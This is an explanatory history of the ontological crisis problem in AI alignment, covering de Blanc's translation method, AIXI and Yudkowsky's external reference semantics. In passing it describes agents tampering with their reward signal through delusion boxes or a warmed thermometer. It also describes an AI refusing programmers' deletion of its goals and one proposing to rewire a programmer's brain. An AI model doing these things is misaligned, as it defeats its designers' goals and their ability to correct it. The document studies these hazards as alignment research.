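# History of the Ontological Crisis Problem in AI Alignment

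## What an ontological crisis is

An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to reach a goal, adopts a new model of the world in which its goal has no clear meaning. The term entered artificial intelligence research through a short paper by Peter de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research group. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. A programmer has to write a goal in the concepts available at the time, and a capable system may later find better ones.

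### The temperature example

De Blanc imagines an agent schooled in classical physics, with the job of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal comes down to a rule about atoms. For the simplest case, a gas of $N$ identical atoms of mass $m$, the textbook rule is

$$T = \frac{m}{3k_B N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2$$

where $v_i$ is the speed of atom $i$ and $k_B$ is a constant of nature. The agent can score any state of the gas with this: take the speeds, compute $T$, and give a higher score the closer $T$ comes to the target.

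Now the agent adopts a quantum model. The state of the region becomes a wave function, a mathematical object used to calculate the probabilities of measurements, which contains no list of atoms with a speed for each. As de Blanc points out, atoms are not sharply defined objects in a quantum worldview. They are not fundamental to it either, so the new model may not include them at all. The agent's code still contains the old formula, but nothing in the new state can be substituted for $v_i$.

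Quantum physics has a notion of temperature, but physicists built it knowing what they wanted temperature for, and the agent's rule includes no instructions for rebuilding itself. Rebuilding also involves choices. In a classical gas, the average energy of motion and the thermodynamic temperature determine each other. In quantum mechanics, atoms keep some motion even at absolute zero, so that classical relation fails in a cold enough region. The old rule alone cannot settle which of the two quantities the agent should now hold steady.

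### Terms

An *ontology*, or world-model, is the set of states, objects and relations an agent uses to represent its environment. A bus timetable has a small ontology that includes stops, routes and times but not engines or drivers. A *utility function* assigns each possible state or history a number for how good it is for the agent. A commuter who cares only about lateness, and minds every minute equally, has a simple utility function that subtracts one point for each minute late.

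A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that the agent infers from observations and never observes directly. Bill Hibbard gives an example in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He can't see his dogs but is confident that they are in the kitchen. He hears nothing, so he believes that they are resting and judges them reasonably happy. The dogs' happiness is the latent variable, which he infers from the silence he observes.

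An ontological crisis is a mismatch between a utility function and its inputs. De Blanc writes $O_0$ for the agent's first ontology and $O_1$ for the one it comes to regard as more accurate. The utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a number to each state of the old ontology, but the agent's predictions are now states of $O_1$. The agent can still work out what each action would lead to, but it cannot rank the results, so it cannot plan until $U$ is translated. De Blanc proposes doing this with a map from the new states back to the old ones.

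In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world-model consists of everyday objects, high-school physics and a little psychology for the people and pets. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics, the robot's utility function receives inputs of the wrong type and the program crashes.

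A crash is one of the milder outcomes. The wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this discussion, also describes an agent that keeps acting on its old goals after they no longer fit its model of the world, and one that revises its goals in a way nobody notices until something goes wrong.

The same entry gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to reconstruct their preferences. Dai doubts that this is a significant example, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter differs very little from the same world without the gods. He thinks physics poses a harder problem for humans. People's everyday models treat pain as a property of a person, but a model of the world as particles has no such property. Dai argues that most people manage because they never really switch models. They keep their everyday model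 and their values, and use a physics formula where it improves a prediction.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar observation. Human values are not defined at the lowest level of description, so they can survive a radical change in what people know about that level. If the temperature agent's goal had referred to warm rooms, and it had kept a model of rooms alongside its model of particles, new physics would not necessarily have disrupted that goal. Dai doubts that this approach would work in a future of copied or merged minds, where the everyday category of a person would no longer apply.

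### Goals defined on sensory inputs

A utility function defined only on *percepts*, the raw inputs an agent receives through its sensors, is immune to the crisis. The agent may change its mind about atoms, but the set of possible percept sequences stays the same. De Blanc names AIXI as an agent built this way.

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, the work of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who gave an introduction to it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). It acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, together with a reward, which is just a number. Its task is to make the sum of its future rewards as large as possible. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, so it considers every computer program that might be generating its inputs. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has received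 so far and weights each survivor $q$ by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short explanations count for most. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter writes the whole agent in one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. Take first a complete history $h$, a record of every action and input up to the agent's last cycle. Let $W(h)$ be the combined weight of all the programs that would answer those actions with those inputs, and let $R(h)$ be the sum of the rewards from the present cycle to the last. The value of the complete history is

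$$V(h) = W(h)\,R(h)$$

A history with cycles still to run gets its value from the histories that could follow it:

$$V(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{o,\,r} V(h\,a\,o\,r)$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are the action, observation and reward of the next cycle, and $h\,a\,o\,r$ is the history with those three added. The sum averages over the possible observations and rewards, and the maximum picks the best action. AIXI works backwards from the last cycle to the present one, then takes the action with the highest value. Nobody can run AIXI, because the calculation is incomputable. A computer could approach the right answer in the limit, but there is no general way to check whether it has reached that answer. Theorists still use AIXI as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, and names incomputability as the main difficulty with both AIXI and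 the measure.

Hutter remarks that any ontology AIXI has is implicit in its programs. One program might simulate atoms, another quantum fields, and a third entities unknown to physics. All of them output observations and rewards, and $R(h)$ adds up only the rewards. AIXI's goal therefore stays defined however often new evidence leads it to replace its physics.

The goal is now about the wrong thing. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about the changes it will make to its environment, and that a reward signal is "only a proxy" for those changes. Suppose the reward depends on how close a thermometer's reading is to 20 degrees. The agent can earn it by heating the room or by holding a warm cloth against the thermometer, and AIXI's formula has no term that favours heating the room. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical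 car with the same weakness, which stops driving after it finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned the worry into an argument about what a reward maximizer would choose, and Hibbard summarizes it. They give the agent access to a *delusion box*, a device that rewrites its observations before they reach it. Let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists. Using the box gives the maximum reward of 1 every time, so this choice is worth at least $P$. Without the box, the agent earns some average reward $r$ below 1 in the worlds that have a box and at most 1 in the others, so this choice is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. Using the box is therefore sure to be worth more once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$. For an agent that earns 0.8 on average without the box, the threshold is about 83%, and the agent can bring $P$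 arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

Hibbard cautions that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because an agent that drugged itself would soon die and collect no more reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau on this question. His reason applies only to tampering that shortens the agent's life, and putting a warm cloth on the thermometer does not shorten it.

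Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment, then evaluates the state of that model. Hibbard cares about his dogs in this way. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them. But the learned model does not exist yet when the designer writes the goal, so the designer has to supply specifications, such as descriptions or images, and hope that they match some structure in the model the agent learns. Hibbard concedes that the match may fail. Defining the goal in terms of the world rather than the sensor, such as a warm room rather than a warm thermometer, therefore brings back the possibility of an ontological crisis.

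### Two versions of the problem

In the temperature example, a single agent changes its own model. A second version of the problem involves two parties with different models, and neither model has to change. For example, a householder might ask an AI system to keep the living room comfortable. She thinks in terms of rooms, draughts and people who feel cold, but the system learned its model from data, and that model may never have contained a variable for comfort. To pursue her goal, the system has to represent it in its own model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this version for human values in general. He argues that people care about latent variables in their own models, which need not correspond to anything in an AI's model or in the world.

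An agent that has just upgraded can compare its old model with its new one. In the two-party case, one of the models is in a person's head, and Wentworth notes that neither the designers nor the AI can inspect it directly. A domain error also happens at a definite moment, whereas a mismatch between a person and a machine can be present from the start without any sign of it.

Later authors understandably treat the two problems as one, because de Blanc's set-up contains both. His programmers write a utility function over an ontology that they understand, and the agent starts out with that same ontology. The programmers' model and the agent's therefore match at first, so the only visible problem is the later upgrade. An agent that learns its ontology from experience has no such shared starting point, so the two-party problem comes first. *Embedded Agency* cites de Blanc and describes ontological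 crises as cases in which objects that "we" value are missing from better models, but it does not specify whether those models are ours or the machine's.

Four questions keep the formulations apart:

| Question | One agent changes its model | A goal passes from a person to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goal? | The agent | The person, whom the AI is supposed to help |
| In whose model is the goal stated? | The agent's old one | The person's |
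| What changes? | The agent's model | Perhaps nothing, since the two models can differ from the start |
| What counts as a correct translation? | The new goal agrees with the old one wherever the old one applied | The AI pursues what the person cares about, and not just her impression of it |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. Requiring the new goal to agree with the old one wherever the old one applied, though it sounds reasonable, does not decide between the two quantum readings of temperature, because they agree in every situation the classical agent dealt with. Dai asks for a scheme principled enough that people would not find its results arbitrary, and he acknowledges that none may exist.

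The main formulations, by date:

- Early 2000s to 2010: writers on Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to be good for humanity, discuss goals whose concepts may not survive a change in the AI's understanding.
- 2011: de Blanc names the ontological crisis and proposes a way to translate a utility function between simple models.
- About 2015: *ontology identification* asks what in an AI's world-model corresponds to the things a goal was meant to be about, with a hypothetical diamond-making machine as the test case.
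- 2020: *model splintering* covers any move between imperfect models that leaves a concept or goal underdefined.
- 2020: the *pointers problem* asks what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to.
- 2021: *eliciting latent knowledge* asks how to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world, including what its sensors do not show.
- 2022 onward: researchers search for human concepts inside trained neural networks and study when two different models can share a concept at all.

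## Friendly AI writing before 2011

Ten years before de Blanc's paper, writers on Friendly AI already worried that an AI's goals might turn out wrong, though they were thinking more of programmers' mistakes than of new physics. The fullest early treatment is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard would fail once the AI improved. The goal therefore had to survive the AI learning far more than its programmers knew.

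### Why a fixed goal resists correction

Yudkowsky calls an AI's final goals its *supergoals*. A *subgoal* is something the AI pursues only because it expects doing so to serve a supergoal. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and a programmer wants to delete G3. The AI predicts that its future self will work towards all three if it refuses, but only G1 and G2 if it agrees. Refusing serves its present goals better, so it refuses.

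Subgoals don't cause this problem. An AI that makes backups to prevent data loss has no reason to keep making them once it learns that the backup program corrupts files. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be open to evidence in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that adding a goal of pleasing the programmer doesn't work. In one of his dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI offers to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects, the AI concludes that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

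### External reference semantics

Yudkowsky's solution is *external reference semantics*, in which the content of a supergoal is a set of hypotheses about Friendliness and not a definition of it. The AI treats Friendliness as something outside itself that it knows about imperfectly. He compares three ways in which an AI might understand its own goal:

- "Achieve whatever my concept of Friendliness contains." The AI can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, an error that Yudkowsky calls wireheading.
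- "Achieve this description of Friendliness." Editing the description no longer helps, because the edited future would not fit the present description. For the same reason, the AI resists improvements from its programmers.
- "Achieve the thing that this description approximates." Editing the description does not change the thing itself, and a programmer's correction is information about it.

Only the last of these is external reference semantics. In Yudkowsky's analogy, an AI could change its concept of the sky from blue to green, but if it understands that the concept refers to something outside itself, it won't expect the sky to change.

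He works through a correction with numbers. The AI is considering some action X, which we can imagine as deleting a user's old files. It thinks that X is probably Friendly, and it has beliefs about what a programmer would type in either case. Spread over 100,000 possible worlds, these beliefs come to:

| | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer types nothing | Total |
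|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

Before any comment, the AI gives X a 10% chance of being unFriendly. If the programmer then types that X is unFriendly, only the 9,009 worlds in which that happens remain, and

$$P(\text{X is unFriendly}\mid\text{programmer says so}) = \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+9} \approx 99.9\%$$

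One sentence from the programmer has reversed the AI's opinion. If the programmers say nothing, the AI shifts slightly the other way, from 90% to about 95% in favour of X, because they are more likely to comment on something bad.

The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to seek corrections. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky gives the plan an 81% chance of achieving actual Friendliness. In most decisions, doubt about the description affects every option equally and cancels out, but not when one option would cut the AI off from further information. In his example, an AI has a 90% chance of choosing the right reading of its goal if it asks its programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so it asks without needing a separate rule of obedience.

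Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. The same arithmetic could describe a system that has several fixed goals and adjusts their weights when certain signals arrive. Unless the AI treats those signals as evidence about something else, they become its real goal, which is the weakness de Blanc later saw in AIXI.

He also considers cases that the programmers never mentioned. In one example, programmers have told a traffic AI, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour, but they have not yet mentioned vehicle 4,145. The AI might expect the same speed to apply because the goal seems stable over time, or because one general rule is the simplest summary of what it has heard. It might also reason about where the instructions came from. A brain scan would show that the programmers produced each statement from a general rule about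 vehicles, so that rule is also evidence about the goal.

### What happens when the concepts change

Yudkowsky's examples concern descriptions that are wrong or incomplete. The temperature agent from the previous section has a formula that no longer applies, and with a fixed utility function it has no other guide to its goal. Under external reference semantics, the agent would believe that the formula approximated something its programmers wanted, so it would still have a reason to look for a better description and could ask them for help.

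The method does not provide that better description. The worked correction assumes that the AI and the programmer mean the same thing by X, and that the AI's model contains programmers, a keyboard and a link between what the programmers type and what they know. If a new model describes only particles or fields, the AI has to find the programmers in it before it can interpret their corrections. An agent could therefore use external reference semantics in an ontological crisis, but Yudkowsky does not raise that later problem in his account of the method.

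His term *philosophical crisis* sounds closer to *ontological crisis*. He uses it for an AI that meets a moral dilemma unlike anything its programmers prepared it for, or discovers a human error basic enough to invalidate almost everything they taught it. His main example is an AI that catches its programmers in a deliberate lie. After an honest mistake, the AI can still use the error-checking methods they gave it, because a mistake on one question doesn't necessarily mean a mistake on another. Programmers who lied might also have corrupted those methods, and their assurances that they can be trusted might be false too.

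An AI in that position has lost confidence in its evidence about the goal, whereas the temperature agent may have good evidence stored in terms that its new model lacks. Yudkowsky's definition arguably covers the later problem, since a radical change in physics might count as "totally uncharted territory", but his discussion concentrates on trust and philosophical error. The solutions he hopes for are also general. The AI might practise on hypothetical crises, or judge its goal code by whether sane programmers would have intended it. Failing that, it might be intelligent enough to find its own solution.

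*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, bases an AI's goals on what an improved version of humanity would want. Its best-known definition, quoted in the LessWrong post *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and goes on to describe people who had grown up further together. People who knew more would presumably understand physics better and could restate their wishes in its terms. On that reading, extrapolation is another tool for handling ontological crises, because the idealized people would do the translation. But the definition does not explain how the AI should model those people or recognize what they want.

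### Learning a category from examples

Programmers who can't define a category can train an AI on examples of it instead. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky questions whether the AI would learn the category they had in mind. He criticizes Hibbard's proposal to build machines that learn to recognize human happiness, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. The more intelligent machines would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when people are unhappy.

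Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd. He replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer of faces, voices and body language that was more accurate than any human and would certainly not confuse a molecular smiley with a happy person.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on what it means to tell two things apart. A computer can trivially tell a photograph of a camouflaged tank from one of an empty forest by their pixels, but it still has to learn which differences matter. He illustrates this with a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network trained to find tanks in photographs. In the usual version, the photographers took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty forest pictures on sunny ones, and the network learned to recognize the weather,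 which separated the training pictures just as well as the presence of a tank did.

The smiley faces raise the same difficulty. Hibbard is right that a superintelligence could tell molecular smileys from people, but Yudkowsky asks why training would make it draw that distinction. If the training examples include only people, a category limited to happy humans and a broader one that also covers the smileys fit the examples equally well.

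A LessWrong reader who returned to the post sixteen years later objected that his argument was too pessimistic about how learning systems generalize, since language models handle many of these supposedly difficult words correctly. That is good evidence that machines can learn human categories from examples, but weaker evidence about Hibbard's design, which makes a recognizer's output the goal of a much more capable machine. Such a goal rewards finding unusual inputs that score well, and answering ordinary questions about happiness doesn't test how a recognizer would handle those inputs.

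The dispute implies the two-party problem described in the previous section, because the designers' category and the machine's may differ from the start.

### LessWrong in 2009 and 2010

LessWrong users explicitly discussed the problem of changing models in 2009. In one thread, readers tried to write down their own utility functions, and one participant began with the domain, the set of things to which the function assigns numbers. The participant rejected states of the universe as the domain because people value processes, such as raising a child, as well as results. Whole histories of the universe seemed a better choice, even if there were something like $10^{10^{10}}$ of them.

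Another participant replied that any such set belongs to one's map of the world and not only to the world itself. Since a person might always learn something that radically changes the map, an explicit utility function would have to cover every map the person might come to have. The participant stated the difficulty clearly but did not name it or offer a method for solving it.

In *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), De Blanc took up another question from the thread and argued against the claim that people can only value their own future experiences. The claim rests on the observation that people make decisions using only what is in their minds. De Blanc accepted this observation but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a mind can predict a whole future, including how many people in it have ice cream cones, and assign a value to any part of that prediction, not just its own predicted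 feelings.

A commenter tested the point with a thought experiment about two pills. One would cure a dying friend but leave you convinced that he had died. The other would let him die but leave you convinced that he was well and living far away. If you would choose the cure, you want your friend to be healthy, not just to believe that he is.

Another commenter objected that an agent has to reconstruct the world from its sense data before it can value anything in it, so a utility function over the world is just a complicated function of sense data. The objection is right about inputs and outputs, but the reconstruction depends on a model that the agent may replace. In the post, De Blanc argued only for goals about the world and did not discuss such a replacement.

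De Blanc discussed the ideas for his 2011 paper with Roko Mijic in 2009 and later thanked him. The acknowledgement does not describe what Mijic contributed, and there is little other written evidence. One question from the LessWrong threads, which another participant attributed to "Roko", comes close to the paper's subject. The question is whether it is rational for people to look for the truth if their values depend on an ontology that is logically inconsistent in a way too subtle for them to notice yet, since finding the truth could destroy most of what they value. It also covers whether the designers of a Friendly AI should guard against this.

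In the AI version, a system improves itself until it suspects a contradiction in the mathematics its designers used to express its values, and it must then decide whether to investigate. One reply was that values were beyond help if they had no way of producing a best approximation after a contradiction was found. De Blanc's paper dealt with the milder case of a model that is consistent but less accurate than its successor.

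By this time the difficulty also had a name. One contributor called it "the ontology problem in FAI", using the abbreviation for Friendly AI, and claimed to have a satisfactory solution. The idea was to define preferences over what an agent should do, with no reference to the outside world. Let $D_A(s)$ be what agent $A$ judges that someone should do in a state of knowledge $s$. Two agents have the same preferences if

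$$D_A(s) = D_B(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

A discovery in physics changes $s$ but leaves the function $D$ alone, so designers could fix $D$ at the start and never revise it.

Another participant pointed out that if $s$ includes everything in an agent's mind, then a person in the mental state of a machine that only wants paper clips would want paper clips too, so every agent would seem to have the same preferences. The two agreed to fix this by having each agent judge the situation from outside. The person and the machine would then disagree about what the machine should do in its own state, so their preferences would differ.

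The participant then asked how someone with a simple ontology could judge what someone with a more accurate one should do. The proposer replied that both are programs working only with their own computations, so their ontologies do not differ. He expected the comparison of preferences to be uncomputable in general. His reply does not remove the difficulty for a designer who wants to copy human preferences, because $D$ has to give the right answer for states of knowledge that contain concepts no human has yet had, and finding it requires the same translation as before.

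The vocabulary was not settled either. In *How to get that Friendly Singularity*, another LessWrong contributor complained that plans for Friendly AI had neglected "the ontological problem". He meant that physics and the wider scientific picture are incomplete, above all because they do not account for consciousness. The contributor with the proposed solution had a different concern, which was to keep preferences fixed as knowledge changed.

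## De Blanc's 2011 paper and the first replies

By 2010, LessWrong users had described the problem several times but had not agreed on a name or a solution. In a May 2011 paper, de Blanc named it the ontological crisis and proposed a procedure that a computer can run, at least on very small models. He hoped the paper would start a discussion and lead others to better methods.

In de Blanc's plan, a programmer writes one utility function, for a model simple enough to understand. Before anyone switches the agent on, a program translates that function into every other model the agent might come to believe. De Blanc explains the translation using only two models, the old $O_0$ and the new $O_1$.

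### Finite state models

The procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each step, the agent acts and the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state produces a sensor reading. Chance can affect both the move and the reading.

De Blanc's example is a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past either end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

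Two kinds of matrix, or table of numbers, describe such a model completely. Each action $x$ has a *transition matrix* $T^x$, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A single *output matrix* $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. For the four-cell corridor, the matrix for stepping right, $T_0^R$, gives the probability of each next cell:

| Next cell | From the first | From the second | From the third | From the fourth |
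|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output matrix, $A_0$, gives the probability of each reading:

| Sensor reading | In the first | In the second | In the third | In the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

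A step right from the second cell always leads to the third, so the corresponding entry of $T_0^R$ is 1. The two middle columns of $A_0$ are identical because the second and third cells look the same. The agent can tell them apart only by moving, for example by stepping left to see whether it reaches the end.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The new matrices follow the same pattern, with three middle cells that look alike. De Blanc thinks the most plausible response is for the agent to stand at the right end of the corridor. He can just about imagine it standing one cell short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

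### Translating the utility function

De Blanc's translation uses a map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ from new states to old ones. To score a new state, the agent finds the matching old state and looks up its utility. The new utility function is therefore $U \circ \phi$, which applies $\phi$ and then the old utility function $U$.

The map has to go from new states to old ones because the agent needs a score for every state of its new model. A map from old states to new ones might miss some new states, which would then have no score.

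A new state may have no single counterpart among the old ones, so $\phi$ is *stochastic*, meaning that it gives each old state a probability. As a matrix, it has a row for each old state and a column for each new one, and every column adds up to 1. The translated utility of a new state $j$ is then an average:

$$U'(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

If $\phi$ gives a new state a 70% chance of matching an old state worth 1 and a 30% chance of matching an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7.

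### Choosing the map

Many different maps would give the agent a complete utility function, so de Blanc needs a way to choose one. He sets three requirements:

- The map depends only on the structure of the two models. The names of the states make no difference.
- If the two models are *isomorphic*, meaning that their states pair off one to one and paired states behave identically, then the map is such a pairing.
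- If the models are nearly isomorphic, then the map is nearly such a pairing.

He defends the last requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. This is reasonable for a corridor that turns out to be one cell longer, but less convincing for his own temperature example, where the classical and quantum models make similar predictions about a warm room but have very different states.

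To measure how close two models are, de Blanc introduces a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. He then borrows from computer science the idea of *bisimulation*, in which each model can simulate the other.

The agent can predict what action $x$ will do in the new model by using $T_1^x$ directly or by taking a detour through the old model. In the detour, it translates its new state into old ones with $\phi$, applies the old transition matrix and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The detour is the matrix product $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, applied from right to left. If the maps are good, it gives nearly the same prediction as $T_1^x$. De Blanc also wants the reverse detour, from the old model through the new one, to give nearly the same prediction as $T_0^x$, and he wants the two models to predict the same sensor readings.

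He measures the errors with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. If outcomes really occur with probabilities $p_i$ and someone predicts them with probabilities $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions are perfect and infinite when they rule out something that can happen. Every move in the corridor has only one possible outcome, so the divergence is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of that outcome. It is 0 for a prediction of 100% and about 1.02 for a prediction of 36%. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns.

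The best maps are those with the smallest total error:

$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

This version corrects a slip in the paper. De Blanc's printed formula has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$ and $\phi A_1\phi^{-1}$ in the two sensor terms, but these products are undefined for the corridor. For example, $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns and $A_0$ has three rows, and matrix multiplication requires those numbers to be equal. His prose gives the right expressions, $A_0\phi$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$. Both models use the same sensor readings, so a predicted reading does not need translating back.

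### The corridor result

De Blanc looked for the best maps by *hill climbing*. His program started with random numbers, made small changes and kept the ones that improved the result. This kind of search can get stuck at a point where no small change helps even though a better answer exists elsewhere, and his program did find several such points. The best of ten runs gave this map $\phi$ from new cells to old ones:

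| Old cell | New first | New second | New middle | New fourth | New fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old second | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old third | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same run gave this map $\phi^{-1}$ from old cells to new ones:

| New cell | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
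| New first | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New second | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New middle | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map $\phi$ matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matches the new second cell to the old second cell and the new fourth cell to the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells.

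The old goal gives the four cells utilities of $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. Multiplying by $\phi$ gives $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent should stand at the right end of the five-cell corridor, as de Blanc wanted.

The maps do less well at predicting movement. Suppose the agent is in the new middle cell and steps right, which takes it to the fourth cell. On the detour through the old model, it starts in the second cell with probability 0.503 or the third with probability 0.496. The step takes it to the third cell or the right end, and translating back gives the correct cell a probability of only

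$$0.503 \times 0.715 \approx 0.36$$

The detour gives the right end a higher probability, about 0.50. The published maps have a total error of about 6.9 over all moves and readings, compared with zero for a perfect match.

De Blanc says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This overstates the recovery for the middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and ends up in the second cell with a probability of 0.360. His table for the opposite round trip mistakenly gives a probability of 0.137 for going from the old third cell to the old first, when his matrices give 0.001.

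The right end is also an easy goal to translate, because the agent sees "right end" only in that cell. If $\phi$ matched the new fourth cell entirely to the old right end, the old model would predict the wrong reading there, and the error would be infinite. The sensor readings therefore rule out de Blanc's second-choice answer, standing one cell short of the end. An agent that valued the reading "right end" would have reached the same cell without any translation.

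### A goal in the second cell

A harder goal is one that the sensors cannot identify, such as standing in the second of the four cells. De Blanc does not try this case, but his map provides the answer. The old utilities are $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, and multiplying by $\phi$ gives

$$(0,\; 1,\; 0.503,\; 0,\; 0)$$

The new second cell gets full credit and the middle cell gets about half. The split is even because the middle cell is equally far from both ends of the corridor, so nothing in either model favors matching it to the old second cell over the old third.

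Whether half credit is right depends on why someone wanted the agent in the second cell. In the old corridor, this cell was one step from the left end, two steps from the right end and a third of the way along. Those descriptions come apart in the new one:

| Reason for choosing the old second cell | Natural utilities for the five new cells |
|---|---|
| It is one step from the left end | $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ |
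| It is two steps from the right end | $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ |
| It is a third of the way along | Something like $(0, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, 0, 0)$ |

The translated goal matches none of these. If the original goal was to stay two steps from the right end, the translated goal sends the agent to the wrong cell. If it was to stay next to the left end, the agent goes to the correct cell but can still make bad choices. For example, if the agent had to choose between staying in the middle cell and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of reaching the second cell and no credit otherwise, it would stay, because the middle cell's value of 0.503 is more than the gamble's 0.5. Yet staying in the middle cell does nothing to meet the original goal.

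De Blanc's method puts the middle cell's 0.503 into the utility function as a fixed score, so the agent has nothing left to find out about the cell's value. The number could instead be treated as about a 50% chance that the middle cell is what the programmers had in mind. An agent that treated it this way would have a reason to ask them, as in Yudkowsky's external reference semantics.

### Limits of the method

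De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and admits it is impractical for large models. A house with 20 light switches, each on or off, has more than a million states. Translating between two models of that size would require two matrices with about a trillion entries each.

The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. De Blanc leaves replacement sensors and motors, models whose time steps differ in length, and continuous quantities such as position or speed for others to deal with. The temperature example at the start of his paper involves continuous quantities, so his method as it stands cannot solve it.

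A deeper limitation is that the method doesn't use the utility function to choose the map. It compares only the two models' predictions, and states with matching predictions can differ in the one respect that someone cares about.

A coin under a cup shows how this can go wrong. The agent can turn the coin over or leave it alone, but it can never look. It wants the coin to show heads and is 90% sure that it already does. Suppose the agent then adopts a new model with exactly the same structure. One map matches heads to heads and tails to tails, and another swaps them. Both have zero error, because turning the coin over changes its state under either map and the sensors never show which side is up. De Blanc requires the method to ignore names, so the agent can't use the labels to choose between the maps. If it picks the swapped map, it will turn the coin over, probably leaving it tails up.

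Comparing the agent's beliefs in the two models would break this tie, since the agent is 90% sure of heads in both, but De Blanc's formula includes only the transition and output matrices. Even with beliefs added, the method would still not account for the reason behind a goal, which was the difficulty with the second cell.

The method also produces an answer when there may not be a good one. Participants in a 2014 LessWrong discussion considered an AI that values immortal souls but whose best model of the world contains none. If the AI searched this model for souls, it would find nothing to value. De Blanc's map would still match every new state to some mixture of old states, because each column has to add up to 1, and the AI would act as if it had found souls. The only warning would be a large total error, and de Blanc does not specify how large an error should make the agent stop.

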